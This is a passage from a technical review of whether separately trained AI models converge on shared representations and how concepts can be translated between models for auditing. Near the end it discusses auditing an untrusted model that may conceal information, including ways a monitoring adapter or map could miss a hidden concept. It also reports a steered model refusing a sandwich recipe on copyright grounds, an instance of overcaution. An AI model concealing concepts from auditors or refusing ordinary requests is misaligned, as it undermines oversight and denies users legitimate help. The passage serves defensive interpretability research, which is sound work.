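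To measure what chance would give, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random one. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, compare all the layer pairs again and keep the best score, just as they do with the real captions. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. If the real score is s, the calibrated score is

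max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

For example, if s is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the calibrated score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0.

They applied this test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. Other measures that use all the distances lost their trend similarly, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Better language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

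Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs they represent closest together. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models that agree on every distance must also agree on neighbours.

### How much agreement is left?

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same pictures as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In a large collection, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car. Pairs of models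 trained on the same kind of data continued to agree. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but not the fine structure within them. They also found that similarity rises with language ability, but that the rise levels off for recent models.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of this fall to the measure. An item's ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. If the number of neighbours counted grows in proportion to the collection, the score stays roughly level. Koepke and colleagues found this too, so the two groups disagree about which test matters. The strict test seems more relevant for auditing, because an auditor needs to tell a diamond from a good picture of one, and the two are close neighbours.

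Researchers also dispute whether only local structure converges. CKA differs from the neighbour measure in two ways, because it covers all pairs of inputs and it uses distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. In the vision model's tree for the four animals, the links run from cat to tiger to zebra to horse. The language model has the same tree if the link from tiger to zebra is the shortest between its two pairs, even though the neighbour score was only 0.5.

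After calibration, the overlap between trees generally rose with model size, much as the neighbour score did. Next, You and colleagues gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. With a weighting that cuts a link to about two-fifths of its value when its length differs by 10%, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value and the tree score 35%. Stricter weightings made the trend with size flatter. The team concludes that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared tree links join nearest neighbours, so the trees add little evidence of global agreement.

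Shi and colleagues also doubt that calibration has refuted global convergence. The layer with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold τ, but it need not be the layer that produced the real score. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the best layer pair changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the comparison at a middle layer or the last layer, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four model families.

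The trends are fragile. In one family, normalizing the activations differently reversed the trends in both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours at the middle layer, and LLaMA-1 had only three sizes to compare. There is good evidence that image models and text models agree on broad categories well above chance, but whether they are approaching a common set of distances is still an open question.

### A proof of perfect convergence

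Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that convergence can be exact in a simplified setting. They study deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of trainable matrices with no non-linear steps in between. They put fixed invertible matrices before and after this series to stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in width, depth and fixed matrices, and may receive different versions of the data, as long as an invertible matrix converts one version into the other. According to the theorem, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, favours solutions in which every layer of one network represents the inputs in the same way as every layer of the other, up to a rotation and a constant factor.

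The task alone does not force this result, because infinitely many networks fit the data equally well. Each layer can undo an invertible change in the one before. With one number per layer, for example, the weights 1 and 4 compute the same function as the weights 2 and 2. SGD favours some of these networks over others because its randomness acts like a small penalty on the average squared size of the gradient. In this example the penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 17 for the first network and 8 for the second, so training drifts towards the second. With matrices, the penalty determines how much the network stretches each direction and leaves only a rotation undetermined. None of Huh and colleagues' three causes contributes to this preference, because all the competing solutions compute the same function with the same capacity.

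The proof has limited application to real networks. It requires errors in the training labels to be independent of the inputs, and both networks to receive the same information. If each network receives relevant features that the other lacks, their representations generally do not converge. The middle layers in the proof's setting also do almost no useful work, since they only rotate and rescale their inputs.

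Convergence also depends on how models are trained. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) prevents perfect convergence, as does training without random batches. Shi and colleagues tested a related linear network with very small, non-random steps. None of 500 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours or distances, even with unlimited data, but adding weight decay made pairs agree reliably. The two findings are compatible because Shi and colleagues gave every run the same version of the data. Weight decay can make repeated runs on the same data agree while making models of different kinds of data diverge.

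### Agreement in what models predict

Language models agree more closely if researchers compare their predictions instead of their activations. For each of a set of contexts, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measures how differently a model treats two contexts by the Fisher–Rao distance between the two sets of probabilities, p and q:

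2 arccos Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ).

The distance between two contexts is 0 if the model predicts the same thing in both. Each model has a table of these distances, and the score for two models is the rank correlation between their tables. Across ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and recurrent networks, the average score was 0.88. The same comparison gave 0.62 for activations in the middle layers and 0.61 for those in the last layer.

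Part of this gap is expected, because two models that both predict text well must assign similar probabilities, while their activations can differ more, as the results on linear identifiability showed. The score of 0.88 is therefore better evidence of a shared task than of shared internal concepts. A linear probe for eight categories of meaning gives more direct evidence of shared concepts. When trained on one model and tested on others, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 72% within a single model and 12.5% by chance.

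### The world or the data?

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the world itself would make models converge. Suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and that no two events share either. One common kind of training gives inputs a high dot product if they often occur together. In the best solution, the dot product of two inputs a and b equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

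log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ].

If buses and roads occur together three times as often as chance would predict, the value for that pair is log 3 whether a model learns from pictures or words, so the two models end up with the same table of values. Colours give some support for this, since arranging them by how often they occur together in images, or in text, produces roughly the layout that people perceive.

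Real pictures and captions do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a caption may not capture a total eclipse and that a picture can hardly convey a belief in free speech. They found that more detailed captions raised the similarity, which fits their argument. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but rejects the Platonic reading, partly because a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation that others could converge on. The formula also doesn't settle the main question, because P is a frequency in the training data. If people photograph and describe the same selection of events, the two tables will match whether or not that selection reflects the world.

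Some sceptics accept that models are converging but deny that the structure of reality explains it. They begin with physics, which looks like the best case for a single correct description. Deriving the laws of heat from the motion of molecules requires an assumption about the early state of the universe, as well as the choice of molecular details that critics of natural abstractions pointed to. Theories at different scales do not merge smoothly either. For example, wave optics doesn't simply turn into ray optics as wavelengths shrink. Where rays bunch together, neither description is adequate and physicists need new concepts. If physics is a patchwork of theories with different basic objects, a system that learned about every scale might end up with a patchwork too.

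They next argue that every measurement is a physical interaction at some scale, made with an instrument that somebody designed with a theory in mind. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and people decide what to photograph and what to write down. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures makes the data more varied, but all of it still depends on human instruments and choices. Vision models and language models thus learn from two records of the same human-scale world of cars, dogs and chairs. Both are also biased toward simple, smooth solutions. On this view, we should expect them to converge, and models trained only on quantum simulations or maps of galaxies might converge on something quite different.

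The sceptics add that researchers readily notice features that recur across networks and more easily overlook others, such as a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Edge detectors do recur, but they are close to the best solution for almost any set of natural images. There is much less evidence that networks share high-level concepts.

The argument from physics seems less important for alignment than the one about data. Even if no single description covers every scale, overseers mostly need concepts like "camera" and "diamond", which belong to one scale. But if models converge because they learn from shared human data, the convergence depends on current training methods, and an AI that learned mainly from its own experiments might not share the concepts of today's models.

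Picozzi's experiment with artificial languages is evidence against architecture as the main cause, at least for predictions. Three kinds of network learned eight pairs of languages with identical word frequencies and equal overall predictability. When the networks were matched for accuracy, switching the language produced more than 99% of the expected change in the distances between predictions, while switching the architecture changed them very little. But the languages described nothing outside themselves, so the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of the world from the effect of the data that records it.

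Other results are mixed. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts from related topics clustered in three of four models, but disguised synonyms clustered in only one. This fits shared patterns of words in text better than a shared understanding of meaning. But Picozzi found a rank correlation of 0.39 between language models and a vision model trained without language, and 84% of it remained after he accounted for which words occur together. Word patterns therefore can't be the whole explanation, although people chose the pictures, so human choices may still have contributed to the correlation.

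To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to record the same world in different ways. For example, they could leave microphones and radar running in a forest, without anyone choosing when to record, and train one model on the data from each. They could then train a second pair on moments that people had selected. If the forest's structure drives convergence, the unselected pair should also grow more similar as the models improve. If human selection drives it, most of the similarity should disappear in that pair. The recordings must be simultaneous because both measures need matched inputs, which is also why researchers can't simply compare a model of galaxies with a model of photographs.

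*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that models that learn to predict the same environment come to represent it similarly to some extent, within limits that depend on architecture. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) extends the question to models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which nobody composed to describe the world.

### From similarity to translation

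If two models had a perfect CKA score, their activations on the tested inputs would differ only by a rotation, a shift and a change of scale, so a translation between them would exist for those inputs. With a score even slightly below 1, any particular concept may be impossible to translate. Suppose that one model's activation has 100 independent coordinates that vary equally, and that one of them records whether someone has tampered with a camera. A second model has only the other 99 coordinates. Over many inputs, their CKA is √(99/100), or about 0.995, yet no map can recover from the second model's activations whether the camera was tampered with.

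A low score can be just as misleading. If the second model has all 100 coordinates but one of them is ten times as large, CKA falls to about 0.20, even though dividing that coordinate by ten translates perfectly between the models. The score also depends on the test inputs, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out about similarity in general. If none of the 1,024 pictures shows a tampered camera, the score is little evidence of how either model represents tampering. A more informative test is to fit a map between the models and check whether it translates the concept correctly. Researchers have tried this with vec2vec, which translates between models' text embeddings, and with rotations between two models' J-spaces.

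Even if a map between two models works on every available input, we may not know what a shared direction means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If two models both respond to good pictures of diamonds as they do to real diamonds, they might both represent "diamond" and mistake the pictures for diamonds, or they might both represent "diamond or picture of one". Two of ARC's human simulators could score as perfectly similar and both miss the same thefts.

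## Can concepts be carried from one model to another for auditing?

Suppose an auditor has found the direction that represents "the camera is faulty" in one model's activations, and the developer then releases a new model. To find the concept in the new model, the auditor needs a map from the first model's activations to the second's, and some evidence that the map preserves this concept.

### Fitting a map to matched inputs

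The simplest method is to run the same texts through both models. Text i then gives a pair of activations, xᵢ from model A and yᵢ from model B, each shifted so that the model's average is zero. If the map may be any matrix W, researchers usually choose it by ridge regression, which minimizes

Σ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the second term keeps the weights small.

If the map has to be a rotation R, this is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. A rotation doesn't change the length of xᵢ, so making the squared error small is the same as making Σ yᵢ · Rxᵢ large. To do this, one adds up the products yᵢxᵢᵀ in a single matrix and splits that matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (its singular value decomposition). Leaving out the stretch gives the answer:

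Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ = U S Vᵀ,  R = U Vᵀ.

For example, suppose model A has the activations (1, 0) and (0, 2) for two texts, and model B has (0, 1) and (−2, 0). The sum of products is the matrix with rows (0, −4) and (1, 0). Its stretches are 4 and 1. Replacing both with 1 gives the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. It maps each of A's activations exactly to B's activation for the same text.

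Such maps date back to at least 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues used a linear map to link the word vectors of different human languages, as Dar (2025) recounts in *mini-vec2vec*. Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015, and Bansal and colleagues in 2021, used linear maps to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, a procedure called model stitching. They tested whether the combined network could still do its task, and linear maps were often enough.

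### Translating without matched texts

In a harder version of the problem, the translator has activations from both models, but no two come from the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) solved this for text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. A text embedding is a single vector that a model produces for a whole passage, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Their method, vec2vec, gives each embedding model two small networks called adapters, one that maps its embeddings into a shared space and one that maps them back out. To translate an embedding from model A to model B, vec2vec passes it through A's input adapter, a network common to all the models, and B's output adapter.

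Training uses four losses. An adversarial loss uses extra networks that learn to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and rewards translations that these networks can't distinguish from real embeddings. A cycle loss, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², penalizes the difference between an embedding and the result of translating it to the other model and back. A third loss does the same for mapping an embedding into the shared space and directly back, and a fourth penalizes changes in the similarities between pairs of embeddings. For one pair of models, leaving out the cycle loss, the similarity loss or the adversarial loss in the shared space reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

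Accuracy here means how often the target model's embedding of the same text is the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated embedding. Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with leaving the embeddings unchanged and with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. They ran optimal transport on embeddings of the same texts from both models, an advantage vec2vec did not have. Dar later tested a linear method on the same models.

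| Translation | Unchanged | Optimal transport | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 98% |
| E5 to GTR | 0% | 0% | 82% | 96% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GTE and Stella, the pair in the last row, are both based on an older model called BERT, and their embeddings already match well enough that the row doesn't test translation. In each of the other three pairs, the two models have different origins.

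The method is fragile. When the researchers trained it fifteen times on a pair of unrelated models, only three runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. For their main results, they kept the best of several runs. On medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia text used in training, accuracy for unrelated pairs ranged from 1% to 60%. Translating into CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, gave accuracy of 0% to 35%.

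Dar's mini-vec2vec is much simpler than vec2vec. It sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and measures how similar the cluster centres are to one another. It then matches the two models' clusters so that these similarities agree as closely as possible. Each text can now be described by how close it is to each centre, and this description means approximately the same thing in both models. The method uses these descriptions to form rough pairs, computes a rotation from the pairs with the Procrustes formula, and uses the rotation to find better pairs for the next round. A run needs only 60,000 texts and takes under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. The method settled on a worse solution for GTE and GTR until Dar used 30 clusters, but even then it was right about 90% of the time.

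Translation can be imprecise even when retrieval is near-perfect. After Dar's final step, with the average embedding subtracted, the average cosine between a translated embedding and the true one was between 0.49 and 0.71. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. That is close enough to pick out one text among thousands, because the wrong texts are mostly further away, but the translation could easily lose a fine distinction within a text.

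### Why a few pairs help so much

The losses that vec2vec uses can't rule out every wrong map. Suppose two unrelated concepts each have their own coordinate in both models, and the two coordinates have the same bell-shaped distribution. A map that swaps them produces embeddings with exactly the right distribution, preserves all similarities, and returns each embedding to its starting point when applied twice. It satisfies all four losses but translates both concepts incorrectly. Real embeddings are unevenly distributed, which is presumably why clusters can be matched at all, but some concepts may not produce a distinctive cluster.

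Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, sort methods by what they are meant to achieve. Translation carries a whole activation from one model to the other, while concept consistency requires the individual concepts in two learned dictionaries to match one to one. Methods also differ in whether they match each input or only the overall distribution. For linear models, the paper shows that cycle consistency does not connect the two systems, and that matching distributions equates only their spreads and correlations.

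In their experiments with sparse autoencoders on real embeddings, neither good translation nor matching concepts reliably produced the other. Training without paired data also failed to match individual inputs, but pairing 1% of the data fixed this. They also tested their concept-matching score against the judgment of people, who saw images that strongly activate a feature in one model and tried to pick its partner in another. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features with good scores as for features from autoencoders trained without any matching.

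An auditor who can run both models can get paired representations by giving both the same text, and any text will do. Unpaired translation matters more to someone who has only a stolen database of embeddings. Jha and colleagues used it to recover some information about the contents of up to 80% of a set of company emails. For auditing, unpaired translation is mainly interesting as evidence that separately trained models share more structure than they need to.

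### One rotation for many words

An auditor cares more about the activations a model uses to compute an answer than about text embeddings, which are final outputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026), Murphy and Brostow compared models at this level, using the vectors that the Jacobian lens gives to words at a chosen layer. They call the whole collection of vectors the model's J-space, a looser use of the term than Anthropic's.

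In one study, researchers took 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation to the vectors of 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them. They steered the receiving model by adding each rotated vector to its activations. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely and "carburetor" less likely. The researchers measured these side effects across about 2,500 other words and correlated them with the side effects of the receiving model's own vector for the same word.

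| Map | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Ridge regression between output vectors only | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted to shuffled words | 0 or less | 0 or less |

The rotation achieves a correlation 92% as high as the best linear map's. This doesn't mean that steering works 92% as well as with the model's own vector. The third row, the most useful control, uses the vectors that the models use to score words in the output layer, without the Jacobian. These already transfer fairly well, so a good part of the agreement comes from how words relate in the output layer, and the layers in between add to it.

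The same procedure works from text into vision. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into the part of a vision–language model that processes image patches. They added it to one half of a picture with a dog on each side. Over many such pairs and four source models, the receiving model named the new object in that half 92% of the time, compared with 90% for a real photograph of the object and under 0.1% without steering. On whole images, a rotation limited to 300 dimensions succeeded 74% of the time. A rotation fitted to 300-dimensional word vectors, which record only how words occur together in text, succeeded 51% of the time, so word statistics explain a large share of the effect but not all of it.

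Because vision–language models learn from captions, the researchers also tested image classifiers that had never been trained on text, and the transfer was much weaker. A rotated word vector raised the right class's score by 3.1 units on a logarithmic scale, about a twentyfold increase in its odds, compared with 0.06 for a shuffled rotation and 13.5 for the classifier's own vector. The rotated vector also raised related classes by two-thirds as much, and the intended class outscored all its relatives in only 47% of tests, against 29% by chance. In such a classifier, a text model's vector for "dog" evidently represents a general kind of animal more than the specific class.

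A rotation is nearly enough to map one model's activations onto another's, even though predictions alone would allow any invertible matrix. Part of the reason is that these models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer uses it. A later layer can still undo a rotation after this rescaling, but it can't undo an uneven stretch, so the angles inside each model are no longer arbitrary. This doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. Image classifiers trained without the usual rescaling matched just as well, and Murphy and Brostow can only conjecture that the rest of the explanation is that the models learn about the same world.

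### One dictionary for two models

The maps so far carry a concept that somebody has already found. An auditor of a new model may be more interested in what it has that the old one lacked, such as a habit that no existing test looks for. Comparing models in this way is called model diffing, and its usual tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one list of features for two models. Each feature i has a single strength fᵢ, computed from both activations, and two directions, one per model:

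x̂_A = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ,  x̂_B = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ.

A feature for French text would have one direction in A and another in B. If only A uses a feature, its direction in B should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore look at the relative length

‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖),

which is about ½ for a shared feature and close to 1 for a feature that belongs to A.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that the training penalty can produce such features by itself. In early crosscoders, the penalty for each active feature was λ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖). If a feature of strength 1 has true directions of length 1 in A and 0.1 in B, and λ is 0.2, minimizing squared error plus the penalty shortens each direction by λ/2, or 0.1. A's direction falls to 0.9 and B's to zero, so a concept that both models have looks exclusive to A. The crosscoder can also wrongly split a shared concept into two features, one for each model,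 because the total penalty is the same as for a single shared feature.

BatchTopK corrects this by dropping the penalty and limiting only how many features may be active. Directions then no longer shrink, and a concept split into two features uses up two of the limited active features where one would do. A further check, latent scaling, measures how strongly a feature that looks exclusive to one model is present in the other model's activations. When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, researchers can also subtract one model's activations from the other's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, this found many more features specific to the chat model than a crosscoder did, and they were highly interpretable. But subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates, which models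 with different architectures don't.

### Comparing different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. They had to correct a bias toward shared features. When the number of features is limited, a shared feature reduces the error for both models at once, so the crosscoder learns features exclusive to one model late or not at all. Their version reserves 5% of its 131,072 features for each model and prevents these from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. They also had to pair activations from models that split text into different tokens. Their method matches the last token of each stretch of text, so if one model has "1989" as a single token and the other has "198" and "9", it pairs "1989" with "9".

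Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with the Chinese model Qwen3 8B on 100 million pairs of activations. They found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened this feature and answered more truthfully when they weakened it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and a DeepSeek model, the researchers found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They had expected to find something like the political features from earlier work, but not a copyright feature.

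Since the design forces some features to be exclusive, a feature's place in the reserved part is weak evidence that only one model has it. As an independent test, the researchers fitted a linear map between the two models without using the crosscoder. They used the map to carry the feature's direction from one model to the other, then steered each model with its version of the direction. A language model judged how similar the effects were. All the political features they highlighted, and the copyright feature, got the top score for exclusivity.

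The method raises many false alarms. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, it found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally also flagged more features wrongly. Some of these features represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Nobody can compute the false alarm rate for real models, because nobody knows which of their concepts are truly exclusive, but Jiralerspong and Bricken write that most of the features in the reserved parts reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour. Each model has about 6,500 reserved features, so an auditor needs a good way to filter them. The researchers screened the labels for anything worrying and then tested the remaining features by steering.

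The method can also miss features. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, which varied the random start and the share of reserved features. The American one appeared in four, and narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in two or three. The researchers accept false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, on the grounds that an auditor can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a feature that never appears. This seems right for a first screening, but because results vary between runs, a clean result from one run is weak evidence that a model has no hidden habits.

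### Reusing probes, steering vectors and readers

If a crosscoder's shared features correspond across two models, they can be used to translate concepts from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and averaged those features' Qwen directions. The averaged vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original vector, so the translation did not require the crosscoder to have a feature that closely matched it.

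Probes and steering vectors need different translations. A steering vector v is added to an activation, so if M is the map from A to B, the vector for B is Mv. A probe w reads an activation, so B's activation h has to be mapped back to A first. If N is the map from B to A, then w · (Nh) = (Nᵀw) · h, and the probe for B is Nᵀw. For example, if B stores a quantity on a scale ten times as large as A's, a steering vector of 1 has to become 10, while a probe weight of 1 has to become 0.1. The two rules give the same result when the map is a rotation, which is one practical reason to hope that rotations are enough. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses both rules, with maps fitted to 12,800 neutral texts.

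Where researchers have measured it, probes built on one model work fairly well on others. The success rate of Picozzi's probe for categories of meaning on other models rose four percentage points, to 70%, when it used only the pattern of distances that all the models shared. When it used only what was specific to each model, it did worse than chance. An auditor could therefore use the shared pattern to carry a probe to a new model, but the probe could miss that model's peculiarities, which would be in the part that isn't shared.

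Translating directly between five models would take twenty maps, one in each direction for every two models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) describes a method that needs only five pairs of linear adapters, which connect each model to a common space that stays fixed after training. Adding a model requires fitting a new pair on unlabelled text. The new model can then use probes, sparse autoencoder features and even a natural language autoencoder that other researchers had trained for a different model.

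*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) does something similar for models that answer questions about activations. One language model, the decoder, answers all the questions, and an adapter for each source model and layer turns an activation into a series of vectors that the decoder can read like words. The adapter first learns to produce vectors from which the decoder can reconstruct the source text. Then both learn to answer questions such as what a person's profession was. The table scores answers about Llama 3.1 8B's activations by similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match.

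| Reader of Llama's activations | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama itself, with an adapter | 0.379 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on Llama | 0.369 |
| Activation oracle made from Llama | 0.362 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on Qwen, with only a new adapter for Llama | 0.346 |

A decoder built from a different model performs nearly as well at half the size. It also read a 34-billion-parameter model about as well (0.377), and training it to read a 12-billion-parameter model took less than half as much computation as having that model read itself. Removing the activations made answers about facts much worse but affected classification much less, so the decoder often does well at classification by learning what answers to expect.

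All the scores are low in absolute terms. The questions all concern the passage of at most 64 tokens that produced the activation, which an auditor normally has. These tests don't measure whether a shared decoder can report something the text doesn't contain, such as a secret word or an unstated conclusion.

### A trusted reader for an untrusted model

With a shared decoder, developers might audit a model that could be hiding something by using an older or weaker model, which they have better reason to trust, to decode its internal concepts. A decoder that starts as a copy of the audited model may supply answers from its own weights, as perhaps happened with the invented Oxford study. A decoder that never trained on that study couldn't do this, and it wouldn't inherit any tendency the audited model has to conceal information.

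The adapter is a weak point because it has to train on the untrusted model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles learned to overlook a hidden word that was present throughout their training, and an adapter might similarly learn to filter out such a word before it reaches the decoder. Fitting the adapter to a version of the model from before the suspect training would help, if the later training hasn't changed the activations too much.

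Carrying a known concept, such as whether the camera is faulty, from the trusted model to the stronger, untrusted one requires only that the untrusted model also represent it somewhere. The theorem on natural latents can give a guarantee in this direction. Translating everything in the untrusted model into the trusted model's concepts is less promising, because it can lose concepts that the trusted model lacks. Suppose the untrusted model's activation has coordinates a, b and t, where t marks the use of a transistor trick that only this model has learned, and the trusted model has only a and b. The best map from the untrusted model to the trusted one keeps a and b and drops t. The trusted model then receives the same input whether or not the trick is in use, and gives the same reassuring answer.

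The auditor could use the map to predict the untrusted model's activations from the trusted model's, then look for t in the remainder. Nelson and colleagues found that this remainder is large even for two training runs of the same small model, so one missing concept would be hard to spot. The map may also look better than it is if it was fitted on neutral texts, because t hardly varies in them and the map can predict almost everything there while losing t. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* therefore measures the fit separately on neutral texts and on texts about the concept, but an auditor can do this only for concepts someone has already thought of.

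Crosscoders make the search more systematic, since t could get a reserved feature of its own. But as Jiralerspong and Bricken stress, a feature exclusive to one model doesn't necessarily mean the other lacks the concept. Llama can discuss agreement with the Communist Party, but it has no single direction that does what Qwen's does. An auditor who finds an exclusive feature still has to work out whether the other model lacks the concept or only a matching direction, and a trusted model that labels the feature from example texts will use the nearest concept it has. Steering gives some independent evidence, because people can watch what the untrusted model does when the feature is strengthened. That worked for the copyright feature, because anyone can recognize its effect when the model refuses to give a sandwich recipe. A feature for the transistor trick might change only which circuits the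 model switches on, and people watching could interpret that no better than the trusted model could.

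## What has matching brains and networks shown?

Overseers ultimately want to translate a model's concepts into human ones, so a person could take the place of the trusted model. Neuroscientists have compared brains with artificial networks for years, but they can measure much less of a brain than an engineer can of a network. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most common method, tracks blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Electrodes can record single neurons, but usually only a few hundred of them.

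### Three standard methods

A voxel has no obvious counterpart among a network's units. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed a way to compare brains and networks without pairing their parts. Researchers show both systems the same pictures and measure how much each system's responses differ between every two pictures. Suppose two voxels respond to a cat with (0, 0), to a dog with (3, 0) and to a bus with (3, 4). The distances between these responses form a dissimilarity matrix.

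| | Cat | Dog | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Dog | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Bus | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A network with three units responds to the same pictures of a cat, a dog and a bus with (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1). Its distances are 1 for cat and dog, 2 for dog and bus, and 2.24 for cat and bus. The correlation between the brain's three distances and the network's is 0.94, so the two systems treat the pictures similarly. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that the matrix of distances captures which distinctions a system emphasizes, and that researchers can compare it across brain areas, people, species and models.

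Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with a brain area without fitting a map between them. Like the related method CKA, it ignores rotations, shifts and changes of overall scale. But a network with one coordinate stretched would score lower, even if it carried all of the brain area's information.

Encoding models allow a much more flexible match between network and brain. They predict each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the network's activations, often with weights chosen by ridge regression, as in maps between two models. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to new pictures. To rule out chance, *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) compares each voxel's score with 1,000 scores from shuffled labels. Because every voxel has its own weights, the map can stretch, mix or ignore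 any of the network's directions. The map also runs only from network to brain, so representing a great deal that the brain does not lowers a network's score very little.

Brain-Score, a public ranking of models, divides a model's correlation with the recordings by a noise ceiling, which is the correlation between two halves of the recorded trials. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) give a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, an area that responds to objects. With that ceiling, a raw correlation of 0.57 becomes a score of 0.70.

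Hyperalignment (where "alignment" just means matching) compares people with one another. Two people's brains encode the same information in different fine-grained patterns, so lining up their anatomy loses much of it. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, describe the usual solution. Let Bᵢ be person i's responses, with a row for each moment of a film and a column for each voxel. The method looks for a rotation Rᵢ for each person that minimizes

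Σ ‖BᵢRᵢ − M‖,

where M is the average of everyone's rotated responses. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* gives the steps. The Procrustes formula rotates the second person's responses to match the first person's, and the average of the two becomes the reference for the third person. After the last person, everyone is matched again to the resulting average.

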